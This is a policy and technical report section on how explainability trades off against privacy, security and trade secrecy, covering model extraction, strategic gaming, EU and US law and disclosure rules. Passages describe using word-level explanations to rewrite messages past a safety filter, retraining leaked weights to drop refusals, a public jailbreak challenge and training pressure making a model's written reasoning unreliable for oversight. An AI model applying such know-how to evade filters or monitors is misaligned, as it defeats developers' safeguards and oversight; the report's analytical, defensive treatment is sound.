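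Explainability and privacy conflict when a useful explanation has to draw on other people's records, especially if there are few of them. A doctor treating a rare disease would learn most from the two or three most similar past patients, but they are also the easiest to recognise, and adding enough noise to hide their identities would make the comparison useless. The two also conflict when a model has overfitted sensitive data and strangers can request unlimited explanations. In such cases, a hospital can show the records to its own doctors under a duty of confidence and give outsiders less detail.

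A lender that withholds an explanation to protect other people's privacy should be able to say whose data the explanation would reveal, to whom, and how much more an attacker could learn from it than from the decision alone. The lender may have other reasons to withhold it, such as fear that competitors will copy its model. Courts have had to decide how far a person's right of access extends when other people's data is involved. But if the applicant asks only for her own figures, the main reasons she was refused, and the name of the team that can correct a mistake, the lender can usually answer without revealing anything about the baker.

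## How explanations affect safety and security

A lender with no privacy reason to withhold an explanation may still withhold it for security reasons. A competitor might use explanations to copy the model, applicants might change their figures just enough to pass, or an attacker might use the published details to do harm. A precaution against one of these risks can be useless against another. For example, limiting how many explanations each person can request slows down copying but doesn't stop an applicant who needs only one.

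### Copying a model through its explanations

Model extraction means building a close copy of a secret model from its answers. Suppose a lender's secret score is 3a − 2b, where a and b are two facts about an applicant. A competitor who sees only the scores can find the weights with two test applications, one with a = 1 and b = 0 and one with a = 0 and b = 1. But if the lender also gives each input's influence (how fast the score changes as that input rises), a single application with any values reveals both weights, 3 and −2.

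The saving grows with the number of inputs. In a simple model that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, needed one explanation where a copier with only the scores would need 784 of them. The model passes its weighted sum through a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, but this is easy to undo:

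$$w=\frac{\nabla f(x)}{f(x)\,\bigl(1-f(x)\bigr)}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $f(x)$ is the score and $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of influences. If the lender used the same curve, an applicant with a score of 0.8 would see influences of 0.48 and −0.32. Dividing both by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 gives 3 and −2 again.

A neural network takes more work because the influences change from one applicant to another. Consider a tiny network with two units, each of which ignores negative values, so that the score is 3 max(a, 0) − 2 max(b, 0). The influences are 3 and −2 when both inputs are positive. If b turns negative, they become 3 and 0, and the jump from −2 to 0 reveals the weight of the unit that switched off. Milli and colleagues find each unit's jump by repeatedly halving an interval along a line of possible inputs. A few more queries show which weights are positive and which are negative.

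This takes on the order of $h \log h$ explanations for $h$ units, regardless of the number of inputs. The proof covers networks with one layer of units and no more units than inputs, so it doesn't apply to the lender's network, which has two layers of twenty units and three inputs.

For other networks, the researchers trained a copy to match both the scores and the influences. A copy of one digit-reading network reached 95% accuracy after 10 explanations, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only scores. For a similar network for colour photographs, it took 100 explanations or 10,000 score-only queries. For two much larger networks, explanations reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging the influences over several noisy versions of an image, a common way to make explanations tidier, gave practically no protection against copying.

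*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) shows that counterfactual explanations can also help someone copy a model. If a lender tells one rejected applicant that an income of 2,050 would have been high enough, and another that debts of 9,500 would have been low enough, each answer marks a point close to the line between acceptance and refusal. With enough of these points, a competitor can work out where the line is.

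All of this assumes that a stranger can submit many invented cases and get an explanation for each, as in the hypothetical online service that Milli and colleagues considered. A bank that explains only real refusals, to people whose identity it has checked, gives much less information to someone trying to copy its model. The risk of copying is therefore a good reason to limit bulk access, but a weak reason to refuse applicants an explanation of their own results.

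### Faithful explanations that hide the rule

Readable models are especially exposed, because a faithful explanation of one decision is usually a piece of the model itself. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) worry that companies will therefore keep using black boxes with unfaithful explanations. Rudin also argues for readable models in high-stakes decisions. By "not transparent" they mean that outsiders can't easily reconstruct the model. In the sense this report has used so far, they want a transparent model that its owner doesn't disclose.

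The method works on a set of rules, each made up of one or more conditions. The lender refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. Under this method, an explanation is faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant met, and it may also contain other conditions that are true of her. Suppose one rule is that the lender refuses everyone with an income below 5,000. A 19-year-old refused under this rule could receive the explanation "income below 5,000 and age at most 20". Everyone who fits that description is refused, but a competitor who reads it doesn't learn that the lender also refuses older people with incomes below 5,000.

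The program chooses the extra conditions that make the description fit as few past applicants as possible. If $R$ is the rule, $C_q$ the other conditions that are true of the applicant, and $A$ the ones the program adds, it solves

$$\min_{A\subseteq C_q}\ \bigl|\{\,i : x_i \text{ meets every condition in } R\cup A\,\}\bigr| \quad\text{subject to } |A|\le l$$

where $x_i$ is a past applicant's file and $l$ is the most conditions the lender is willing to add. To see how this works, imagine that 800 past applicants had incomes below 5,000. Of these, 600 also had savings below 5,000 and 90 were aged 20 or under. If the program may add only one of these two conditions, it adds age, because that gives away the least.

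Finding the best combination of conditions is computationally hard in the worst case. A method that adds the most useful condition at each step usually takes less than a tenth of a second and excludes at least 63% as many past applicants as the best combination would. If an earlier explanation fits a new applicant, the program reuses it, so a competitor who sends similar cases learns nothing new.

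Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets with 10,459, 1,000 and 480 records. A simulated attacker made 2,000 queries using several tactics, such as changing one input to a value just outside the latest explanation. On the two larger datasets, the attacker's copies of the lender's model were usually less accurate than when the lender gave out the plain rule or added random conditions. In some tests, the attacker did hardly better with the explanations than without any. The method's benefit was less clear on the smallest dataset.

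LIME did worse on faithfulness, measured by the share of applicants the model accepted who nevertheless fitted an explanation given for a refusal. The shares for LIME were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% on the three datasets, against zero for the new method. However, the zero follows from the definition, since anyone who meets a rule's conditions and some others must also meet the rule. Giving out the plain rule also scored zero.

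The 19-year-old may well conclude from her letter that her age counted against her. Izza and colleagues consider such conditions redundant and remove them from decision-tree paths, while Zhong and colleagues add them on purpose. Zhong and colleagues argue that the lender could split its rule in two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older, without changing any decision. The explanation would then be a complete rule of the new model.

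This is mathematically correct, but it allows too much. The lender could also split the rule by whether an applicant's surname begins with K, and then give her surname as part of the reason. Allowing such splits also undercuts the paper's own requirement that an explanation reveal the reasoning the model actually used. In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues count it as an advantage that outsiders can't tell which inputs the model uses, but the applicant is one of those outsiders. She might wait until she turns 21, apply again with the same income, and be refused again.

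The added conditions also make discrimination harder to spot. A lender that refused people for being young could send the same letter and, if anyone complained, claim that the age condition had been added and played no part in the decision. Zhong and colleagues suggest adding a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal. This tells applicants that the letter may leave out reasons, but not that some of the reasons it lists may have made no difference.

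The method protects against copying as claimed, and its explanations are more reliable than LIME's. But keeping the lender's rule secret makes the decision harder for the applicant to understand. If the lender uses the method at all, it should tell her that some of the conditions may not have mattered and show a regulator the original rule. Giving her the plain rule and limiting bulk requests would serve her better.

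### When publishing a rule invites gaming

Gaming means changing the facts a decision depends on without changing what the decision-maker cares about. If a company publishes that it audits every expense claim of 1,000 or more, dishonest employees will claim 999. If a lender publishes that it refuses people with debts above 10,000, some applicants will pay off part of their debts. This is not gaming, because it makes them safer borrowers.

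Spain's tax authority monitors firms more closely once they report revenue above €6 million. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms cluster just below that threshold to avoid the stricter checks. An earlier working paper, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, used data from 1999 to 2007 to estimate that such firms cut their reported revenue by €101,000 on average.

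A field experiment with more than 400,000 people in the United States who had student loans provides evidence for the helpful response. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) found that emailing borrowers to say their credit score was available reduced late payments. According to Quartz's *how to improve your fico credit score by using email*, 16.8% of those who got the emails had an account at least 30 days overdue, compared with 17.5% of the others, a difference of only seven people per thousand. The emails pointed people to their score and not to the formula behind it, so the experiment doesn't show what publishing the formula would do.

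### Designing a rule that people can know

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that pupils do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school selected pupils by counting those books, parents would soon buy books they didn't plan to read.

In their model, the school publishes a rule $f$, which gives 1 for admission and −1 for rejection. A family whose true situation is $x$ then presents whichever situation $u$ serves it best, after subtracting the cost $c$ of the change:

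$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{u}\,\bigl[f(u)-c(x,u)\bigr]$$

Suppose a school wants pupils from homes with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.02. Admission is worth 2 more to a family than rejection, so a family will buy books to get in if they cost less than 2 in total. If the school publishes a threshold of 100, a family with one book will buy 99 more for 1.98. If it publishes a threshold of 199, a family with 100 books will still buy 99, but a family with 99 won't buy the 100 it needs, because they would cost 2. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wanted, although some families who already had enough books have to buy more.

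The higher threshold works only if families know about it. If the school keeps it secret, a family with 120 books might guess that 150 is enough and lose its place. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss the price of opacity:

$$\text{price}=\operatorname{err}(f,\hat f)-\operatorname{err}(f,f)$$

The first term is the error rate when people respond to their guess $\hat f$ about the rule, and the second is the error rate when they know the rule. In a simulation with 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, the first exceeded the second by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096.

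Much of this harm fell on qualified applicants. When people had little information, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have got a loan under a published rule were refused under a secret one. One woman would have been approved on her true figures, but nearly all her contacts on the site had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, changed her figures and was refused.

These results depend on the assumption that the lender designed its rule for people who know it. Ghalme and colleagues accept that keeping the rule secret would be better in some cases. Their labels also came from the site's own risk scores, so the experiment measured agreement with those scores, not whether borrowers repaid.

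*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a lender that keeps changing a secret rule while applicants respond to earlier versions. Secrecy can multiply the lender's mistakes by a factor on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how long people remember old rules. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the factor is about ten. This is a worst case, and secrecy might harm an ordinary lender far less.

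Revealing how a model classifies people can also make it less accurate. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) gave 1,557 people in Kenya an app that recorded how they used their phones, as some lenders' apps do. Participants could earn money if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. When the researchers revealed the rules, the accuracy of standard models fell by 23% on average.

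The researchers then built models that gave less weight to behaviour that people could easily change. Outgoing calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and average call length was easier to manipulate than variation in call length. Revealing the rules of these models reduced accuracy by only about 8%. A lender that relies on income and debts would probably lose less accuracy, because the participants were paid to fool the app and phone habits are much less closely tied to income than debts are to repayment.

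Decision-makers also have options between keeping a rule secret and publishing it in full. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) gives an example in which a decision-maker does best by announcing that its rule is one of two possibilities. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), choosing at random between two published decision trees sometimes worked better than using the best single tree. Random selection might suit a spam filter, but a lender would struggle to justify a refusal that depended on chance.

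It is better still if people respond by becoming more qualified. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes models designed to encourage this. On all five datasets tested, a larger share of the people who changed their figures really improved under these models than under a standard one. If the lender can't predict which changes are real improvements, the paper's analysis favours a rule that treats the changes as gaming.

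### When secrecy about a rule is warranted

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that decision-makers raise the threat of gaming far too readily. They set out four conditions that must all hold before disclosure can do serious harm of this kind:

- The facts the rule uses are only loosely connected with what the decision-maker wants to know.
- People can change the facts that the disclosure concerns.
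- Changing them is worth the cost.
- The change improves the result without making the person more deserving of it.

The audit threshold meets all four conditions. An auditor can tell little about whether a claim is honest from its size, and an employee can type 999 as easily as 1,400. The lender's debt limit usually fails the last condition, because someone who pays off a debt is a better risk. But it meets that condition if an applicant borrows from her brother to pay the bank, because her file then shows less debt although she owes just as much. The lender can deal with this by asking about private loans and checking bank statements, without hiding the limit.

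Even the company with the audit threshold could deter false claims without secrecy, by announcing that it checks every claim of 1,000 or more and a random 20% of the smaller ones. A false claim of 999 would then succeed 80% of the time. If the company rejects the false claims it catches and adds a penalty, such claims lose money on average once the penalty exceeds 3,996 (0.8 × 999 ÷ 0.2). A company that can't impose such a penalty has a stronger reason to keep its criteria secret.

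The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, keeps secret the formula it uses to choose tax returns for audit and the score it gives each return. Courts have accepted that people could use their scores to avoid an audit. Secrecy is easier to defend here than in lending, because a person can avoid an audit without becoming more honest. But the agency could publish figures on whom it audits and how often it finds errors, which would let outsiders look for bias without showing anyone how to avoid an audit.

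Cofone and Strandburg point out that partial disclosure is often enough. Banks and credit bureaus commonly say which facts they consider but not how much each one counts. Models that combine hundreds of facts are also difficult to game, since changing one fact may achieve little. This helps a lender that wants to publish its list of inputs, but the list does not tell an applicant why she was refused.

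Decision-makers also have reasons to exaggerate the threat. A rule based on weak evidence is easy to game, so the decision-makers with the worst rules may be the ones who most want to hide them. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a software company that screens job applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines. Anyone who learned this could buy a subscription. If the company used grades in software engineering courses instead, it could publish the criterion, and some applicants would study harder in response.

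### Withholding details of powerful models

An applicant who games a loan rule costs the lender money. The stakes are higher with large general-purpose models that might help someone break into computer networks or make a weapon. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. They argue that publishing too much about the training or the filters would help people get around these safeguards.

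The argument is strongest for a model's weights, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't recall the copies. Even Meta, long the best-known American advocate of releasing weights, has become more cautious. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

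Explanations can also help attackers get past a filter. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 0.5 for danger, and the developer publishes how much each word contributed to the score. An attacker whose message scores 0.6 can see which words to replace. The attacker uses the explanation much as the copier did in the 3a − 2b example, but only needs to find one message that gets through, not reconstruct the filter.

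Security engineers have long argued against protecting a system by hiding how it works. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that the design of a military cipher should not need to be secret and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, because users can replace a stolen key more easily than the whole design. A public design also lets outside experts find weaknesses before an enemy uses them.

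Hardt and colleagues likewise argue that information about classifiers leaks, and that outsiders can often learn a classifier's rule by watching its results. Björkegren and colleagues warn that "security through obscurity" leaves systems exposed. A developer should therefore assume that attackers will eventually learn how its filters work.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish everything, and it fits AI imperfectly because a filter has no key cleanly separate from its design. The nearest equivalent is its weights, which a developer can replace by retraining. An attacker with the weights could test millions of messages on a private computer without anyone noticing. On the developer's service, each failed attempt leaves a record, and the developer can close the account. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives real protection, much more than hiding the general method does.

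Anthropic drew roughly this line in early 2025. It published the method behind its "constitutional classifiers", filters trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and invited the public to try to defeat a demonstration version. Four participants got through all eight levels of the test, but this meant Anthropic learned about the filters' weaknesses from people who had agreed to report them.

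In December 2026, its interpretability team was similarly open about the limits of its monitors, which helps outsiders judge how far to trust the monitors. A list of the exact patterns that trigger them would be more useful to an attacker.

### Safety as a cover for commercial secrecy

Developers also keep details secret because of competition, and they don't always separate this reason from safety. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in 2023, gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, and cited both competition and safety. Readers couldn't tell which reason applied to which omission. OpenAI said it planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

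The way to test a claim that disclosure is dangerous is to ask what the information would let an attacker do that would otherwise be impossible or much harder. A working method for defeating a filter is unsafe to publish until the developer has fixed the fault. A list of the languages in which the developer tested the model is clearly safe to publish, because it helps hospitals and banks more than it helps attackers. Training data is harder to judge. Publishing a dataset that contains instructions for making a pathogen could be dangerous, but naming the newspapers and book collections that a developer used mostly creates commercial or legal trouble.

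Public bodies can also conflate different reasons for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg quote an FBI official who argued that discussing phone-tracking equipment in court would help criminals develop countermeasures. That may be true of technical details, but if the police won't discuss how they use the equipment, a court can't easily check whether they used it lawfully.

Cofone and Strandburg describe how Reddit, the discussion site, published nearly all of its code, withholding only the part it used to stop automated accounts from manipulating votes. A developer that wants to withhold information for safety should likewise be able to identify the part that needs protection and let independent testers see it under a duty of confidence.

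### Explanations that make systems safer

The influences that show an attacker which words to change can also show the developer these weaknesses before release. Hiding the pneumonia model's asthma rule from doctors for security would have protected nobody and might have harmed patients.

Security researchers have a routine for disclosing faults when the information could help both attackers and defenders. They tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair and then publish the fault. Google's Project Zero, which looks for faults in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The deadline gives developers more reason to fix a fault, because they can't keep it secret indefinitely. AI developers can follow the same routine, although retraining a model may take longer than correcting a line of code and may not remove the fault completely.

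Reports of what went wrong inside a company can help its competitors. Once Google had disclosed its accidental penalty on written reasoning, other developers could check their own training for the same mistake. The episode also resembles gaming, because the penalty made the written reasoning an unreliable guide to the model, much as publishing the book count makes it an unreliable guide to a pupil. Secrecy towards outsiders would not have prevented this, because the pressure came from the training.

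Explanations can help a lender learn from smaller accidents. For example, its data supplier might start sending debts in cents, so that a debt of 120 arrives as 12,000. Refusals would rise, and the explanations for nearly all of them would list debt as the main reason. Staff who read twenty of these explanations could find the fault in an afternoon and then warn other lenders that use the same supplier. The warning would need to include the supplier's name, the date of the change and the wrong unit, but none of the weights from the lender's network.

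## How law and policy balance explainability against other principles

A lender may withhold part of an explanation to protect another borrower's privacy or to stop a competitor from copying its model, but an applicant it refuses still needs reasons she can check and contest. Policy documents usually call for a balance between these interests, which leaves open who weighs them and what the applicant receives if the lender's interest is stronger. Courts and lawmakers have had to answer both questions.

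### What the guidance documents ask for

Paragraph 38 of UNESCO's Recommendation makes the appropriate level of transparency and explainability depend on a system's context and impact, because there "may be a need to balance" them against principles such as privacy, safety and security. Under the same paragraph, people should still know when AI has informed or made a decision, and they should be able to get the reasons for any decision that affects their rights and freedoms. A lender could cite the paragraph to keep its network's weights secret, but could hardly use it to justify refusing someone a loan without giving reasons.

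Paragraph 11 covers conflicts between any of UNESCO's principles. Whoever faces one should assess the particular situation, and any limit on a human right must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. A limit can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a lender might send no refusal letters in order to protect a baker whose file resembles the applicant's. This might be lawful but unnecessary, because the lender could leave the baker out of the letter. Secrecy could also be necessary to protect a minor commercial advantage but disproportionate if a family loses its house without learning why.

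NIST expects less from analysis. It accepts that interpretability can conflict with privacy or accuracy, and that studying a system can show how large the conflict is but not what to do about it, because that depends on the values at stake. In the privacy experiments on film reviews, for example, stronger protection cut a model's accuracy from 81% to 74%, and further experiments couldn't show whether the protection was worth those seven percentage points. NIST asks organisations to resolve such conflicts openly and be able to justify the result. It also tells them to consider the cost of transparency and the need to protect proprietary information, and a company can easily use these considerations to justify disclosing less.

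The European Commission's expert group set out a stricter procedure in its 2019 guidelines. An organisation should identify the interests in conflict, assess the risks of each option, including risks to fundamental rights, and record its reasons. Whoever makes the decision is accountable for it and must keep it under review. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, the organisation should not go ahead with the system in that form. The procedure therefore allows for giving up the system, whereas people who talk of balancing principles tend to assume that an organisation will use it and that only the amount of explanation is undecided. However, the organisation that wants to use the system also decides which trade-offs are acceptable.

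### A refusal over ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the same conflict under binding law. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in such assessments.

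The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. The information it sent, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain more. The company argued in court that a trade secret excused it from doing so, but lost in October 2019. It still gave CK nothing further, and when she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the court's decision, the city found that the company had already done enough.

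CK challenged the city, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information she should receive. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different people get the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

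The Court of Justice, answering questions from Vienna, took a different view and held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But a company can't avoid the duty to explain by saying its system is complicated. CK has to be able to understand which of her personal data the system used. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, the kind of counterfactual explanation Wachter and colleagues proposed.

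The lender that publishes all 521 numbers in its network would therefore fail this test. A lender could pass by telling the applicant that the network used her income, debts and payment record, and would have accepted her with an income of 2,050 or debts of 9,500. A lender that used an applicant's address could not mislead him by mentioning only his debts, because the ruling requires it to tell him which data it used. A lender also could not give the old rule on the card as its reason for a refusal made with the network, since the network did not apply that rule.

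The GDPR gives people a separate right to see the data itself, so the applicant can find out that the lender recorded debts of 12,000. CK could likewise demand the credit profile the company had actually supplied to the operator, and an explanation of why it differed from what she had been told.

### Who weighs a trade secret

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The card in the lender's locked drawer might well qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access when granting it would compromise such a secret.

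The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a state can't decide in advance how to balance interests that must be weighed case by case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The person may receive only part of the information, but the company can't use these concerns to refuse all of it.

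This is useful for the twelve months of scores on the expert's list, which belong to other customers with their own right to privacy. A judge could use the scores to check the company's account without showing them to CK. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, and the GDPR lets them demand whatever they need. In disputes over stolen trade secrets, EU law also lets courts publish a redacted judgment and limit access to documents and hearings to a few people, as long as these include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. The Vienna court asked whether it could go further and examine the material alone. The Court of Justice left the Vienna court to decide, case by case, whether to pass on some or all of the material.

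The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the Court doesn't decide the dispute itself. So the ruling settles who does the weighing but gives little guidance on how much weight a given secret should get.

### A fraud model that the court could not check

The Dutch government was even more secretive about SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined records from several public bodies to flag people for investigation of possible benefit, tax or employment fraud. The law let it use seventeen categories of data, including debts, housing and benefits. A flag did not prove fraud, but it could lead to an investigation. The government had no duty to tell people individually that SyRI had processed their data.

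Civil rights groups sued. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud is an important aim and that a government may use new technology for it. But the European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to interfere with private life only where this is necessary in a democratic society, and the court found that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The system was too hard to inspect, and people had no way to discover mistakes and defend themselves against them. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, since the authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. It held that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

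The government's worry about gaming was reasonable for some indicators. If a very low water bill suggests that nobody lives at an address, a dishonest claimant can leave a tap running. That is a reason to keep the indicator from claimants, but not from judges. Yet the government gave the court nothing it could verify either, and the court could not even establish how sophisticated the system was. A state that had let independent experts test the model, told people when the model flagged them and shown the court the results would have had a much better case. SyRI is a decision of one Dutch court at first instance and doesn't bind other countries, but its reasoning relies on a convention that nearly all European states have joined.

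### Two duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The areas listed in its Annex III include assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud.

Article 13 sets out what a system's provider, the company that develops it, owes its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. It must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight, and, where relevant, how the system performs for particular groups and what it can provide to help explain its output. A lender that buys a credit-scoring network would benefit from these duties, but an applicant it refuses would get nothing directly from Article 13.

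She can instead rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, which lets her demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must affect her legally or in a similarly significant way, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. National or EU law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, doesn't already provide it.

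Article 86 therefore matters most for decisions that a person makes with a computer's help. If the network alone refuses the applicant, she can use the GDPR's right to an explanation. That right may not apply if a loan officer reads the score and makes a genuine decision, but Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output. The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. The network clearly meets this definition, but a card that a manager wrote by hand probably doesn't, so Article 86 may not require an explanation when the lender uses the model that is easiest to explain.

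The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Article 13 will now apply to the systems in Annex III, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives a new date of 2 August 2028.

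Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions listed in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, so, read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. A lender could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 before December 2027, and an applicant could reply that lawmakers would have listed Article 86 if they had meant to delay it. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, the applicant should ask for an explanation under both laws.

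### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, lenders must generally notify applicants of a refusal within 30 days and either include the specific principal reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. A lender can't just say that an applicant failed to meet its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, another law requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, so that the applicant can get a copy and dispute mistakes.

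The required reasons are brief. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

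The two methods can disagree. On the points card, the refused applicant gets 18 points for income, loses 24 for debts and loses none for missed payments. Suppose people who just pass get 23 for income and lose 21 for debts and 2 for missed payments, which gives 20 + 23 − 21 − 2 = 20. She is 5 points behind them on income and 3 behind on debts, so income is listed as the first reason. Now suppose all applicants average 25 points for income and lose 10 for debts. She is 7 behind on income and 14 behind on debts, so debts are listed first. On a card with thirty lines, the choice of comparison could determine which reasons she is given. SHAP has the same weakness, because its numbers depend on the baseline.

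In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons, and that they can't tick the nearest item on a sample form if it isn't the real reason. An agency can withdraw such guidance without a new law, but the basic duty is in the statute and the regulation.

American lawmakers decided in advance that an applicant's interest in learning a few reasons outweighs a lender's interest in hiding them, so the two are not weighed case by case. They kept the required disclosure small enough to leave most trade secrets intact. An American lender in Dun & Bradstreet's position could not have used trade secrecy to withhold the principal reasons. But these rules give a refused applicant no right to learn what income would have been enough.

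### Developers of the most capable models

Other rules govern what developers of the most capable models must publish. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing a new model, they must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use and the languages it supports. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise the results for each new model. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days.

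A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. The required explanation addresses the problem in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, where readers couldn't tell whether a given omission was made for competitive or safety reasons. But the developer first decides what to redact, and the state doesn't automatically see the unredacted version.

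In the EU, regulators can get more information about a general-purpose AI model than the companies that build products on it. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it helps developers meet binding duties in the AI Act. Its documentation form specifies who receives each piece of information. Companies that build on a model learn, for example, which inputs it accepts, while authorities can request details such as the computing power and energy used in training. The Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of the training content.

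For models that pose the most serious risks, developers who sign the code send their safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. They publish a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove passages that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can therefore check whether a passage missing from the public summary was dangerous, while a reader in California has to take this on trust. European Parliament Research adds that, unlike following a harmonised standard, following the code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act.

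### What the lender tells each audience

The code's method of sorting information by recipient also works for loans. A lender can tell the applicant or the regulator something without disclosing it to everyone, which removes much of the conflict between explanation and secrecy. NIST likewise asks for information tailored to a person's role.

Where a conflict remains, a proportionality test addresses it in steps. The lender must first identify the interest it wants to protect and show that this interest is legitimate. It must then show that withholding the specific piece of information would protect that interest, and that no less drastic measure would be enough. The benefit of secrecy is weighed against the harm to the person denied the information only if the lender has shown all of this.

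Suppose the lender wants to withhold the main reasons for the refusal from the applicant to stop competitors from copying its network. That aim is legitimate, but the lender could protect its network by limiting bulk requests instead, so it has to send her the reasons.

The network's weights are different. Anyone who has them has the whole model, so no milder measure would protect it once they were public. The last step then decides. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has expressed this step as a formula, which in simplified form is

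$$W=\frac{I_a\times R_a}{I_b\times R_b}$$

Here $I_a$ is how seriously secrecy would harm the applicant and $I_b$ is how seriously disclosure would harm the lender, with 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. $R_a$ and $R_b$ are how reliable the evidence for each harm is, with 1 for certain, ½ for plausible and ¼ for barely supported. (Alexy also includes the general importance of each principle, treated as equal here.) A result above 1 favours disclosure. An applicant who already has the main reasons loses little without the weights, while the lender would certainly lose its model if it disclosed them. The result is (1 × 1) / (4 × 1) = ¼, so the lender may withhold the weights.

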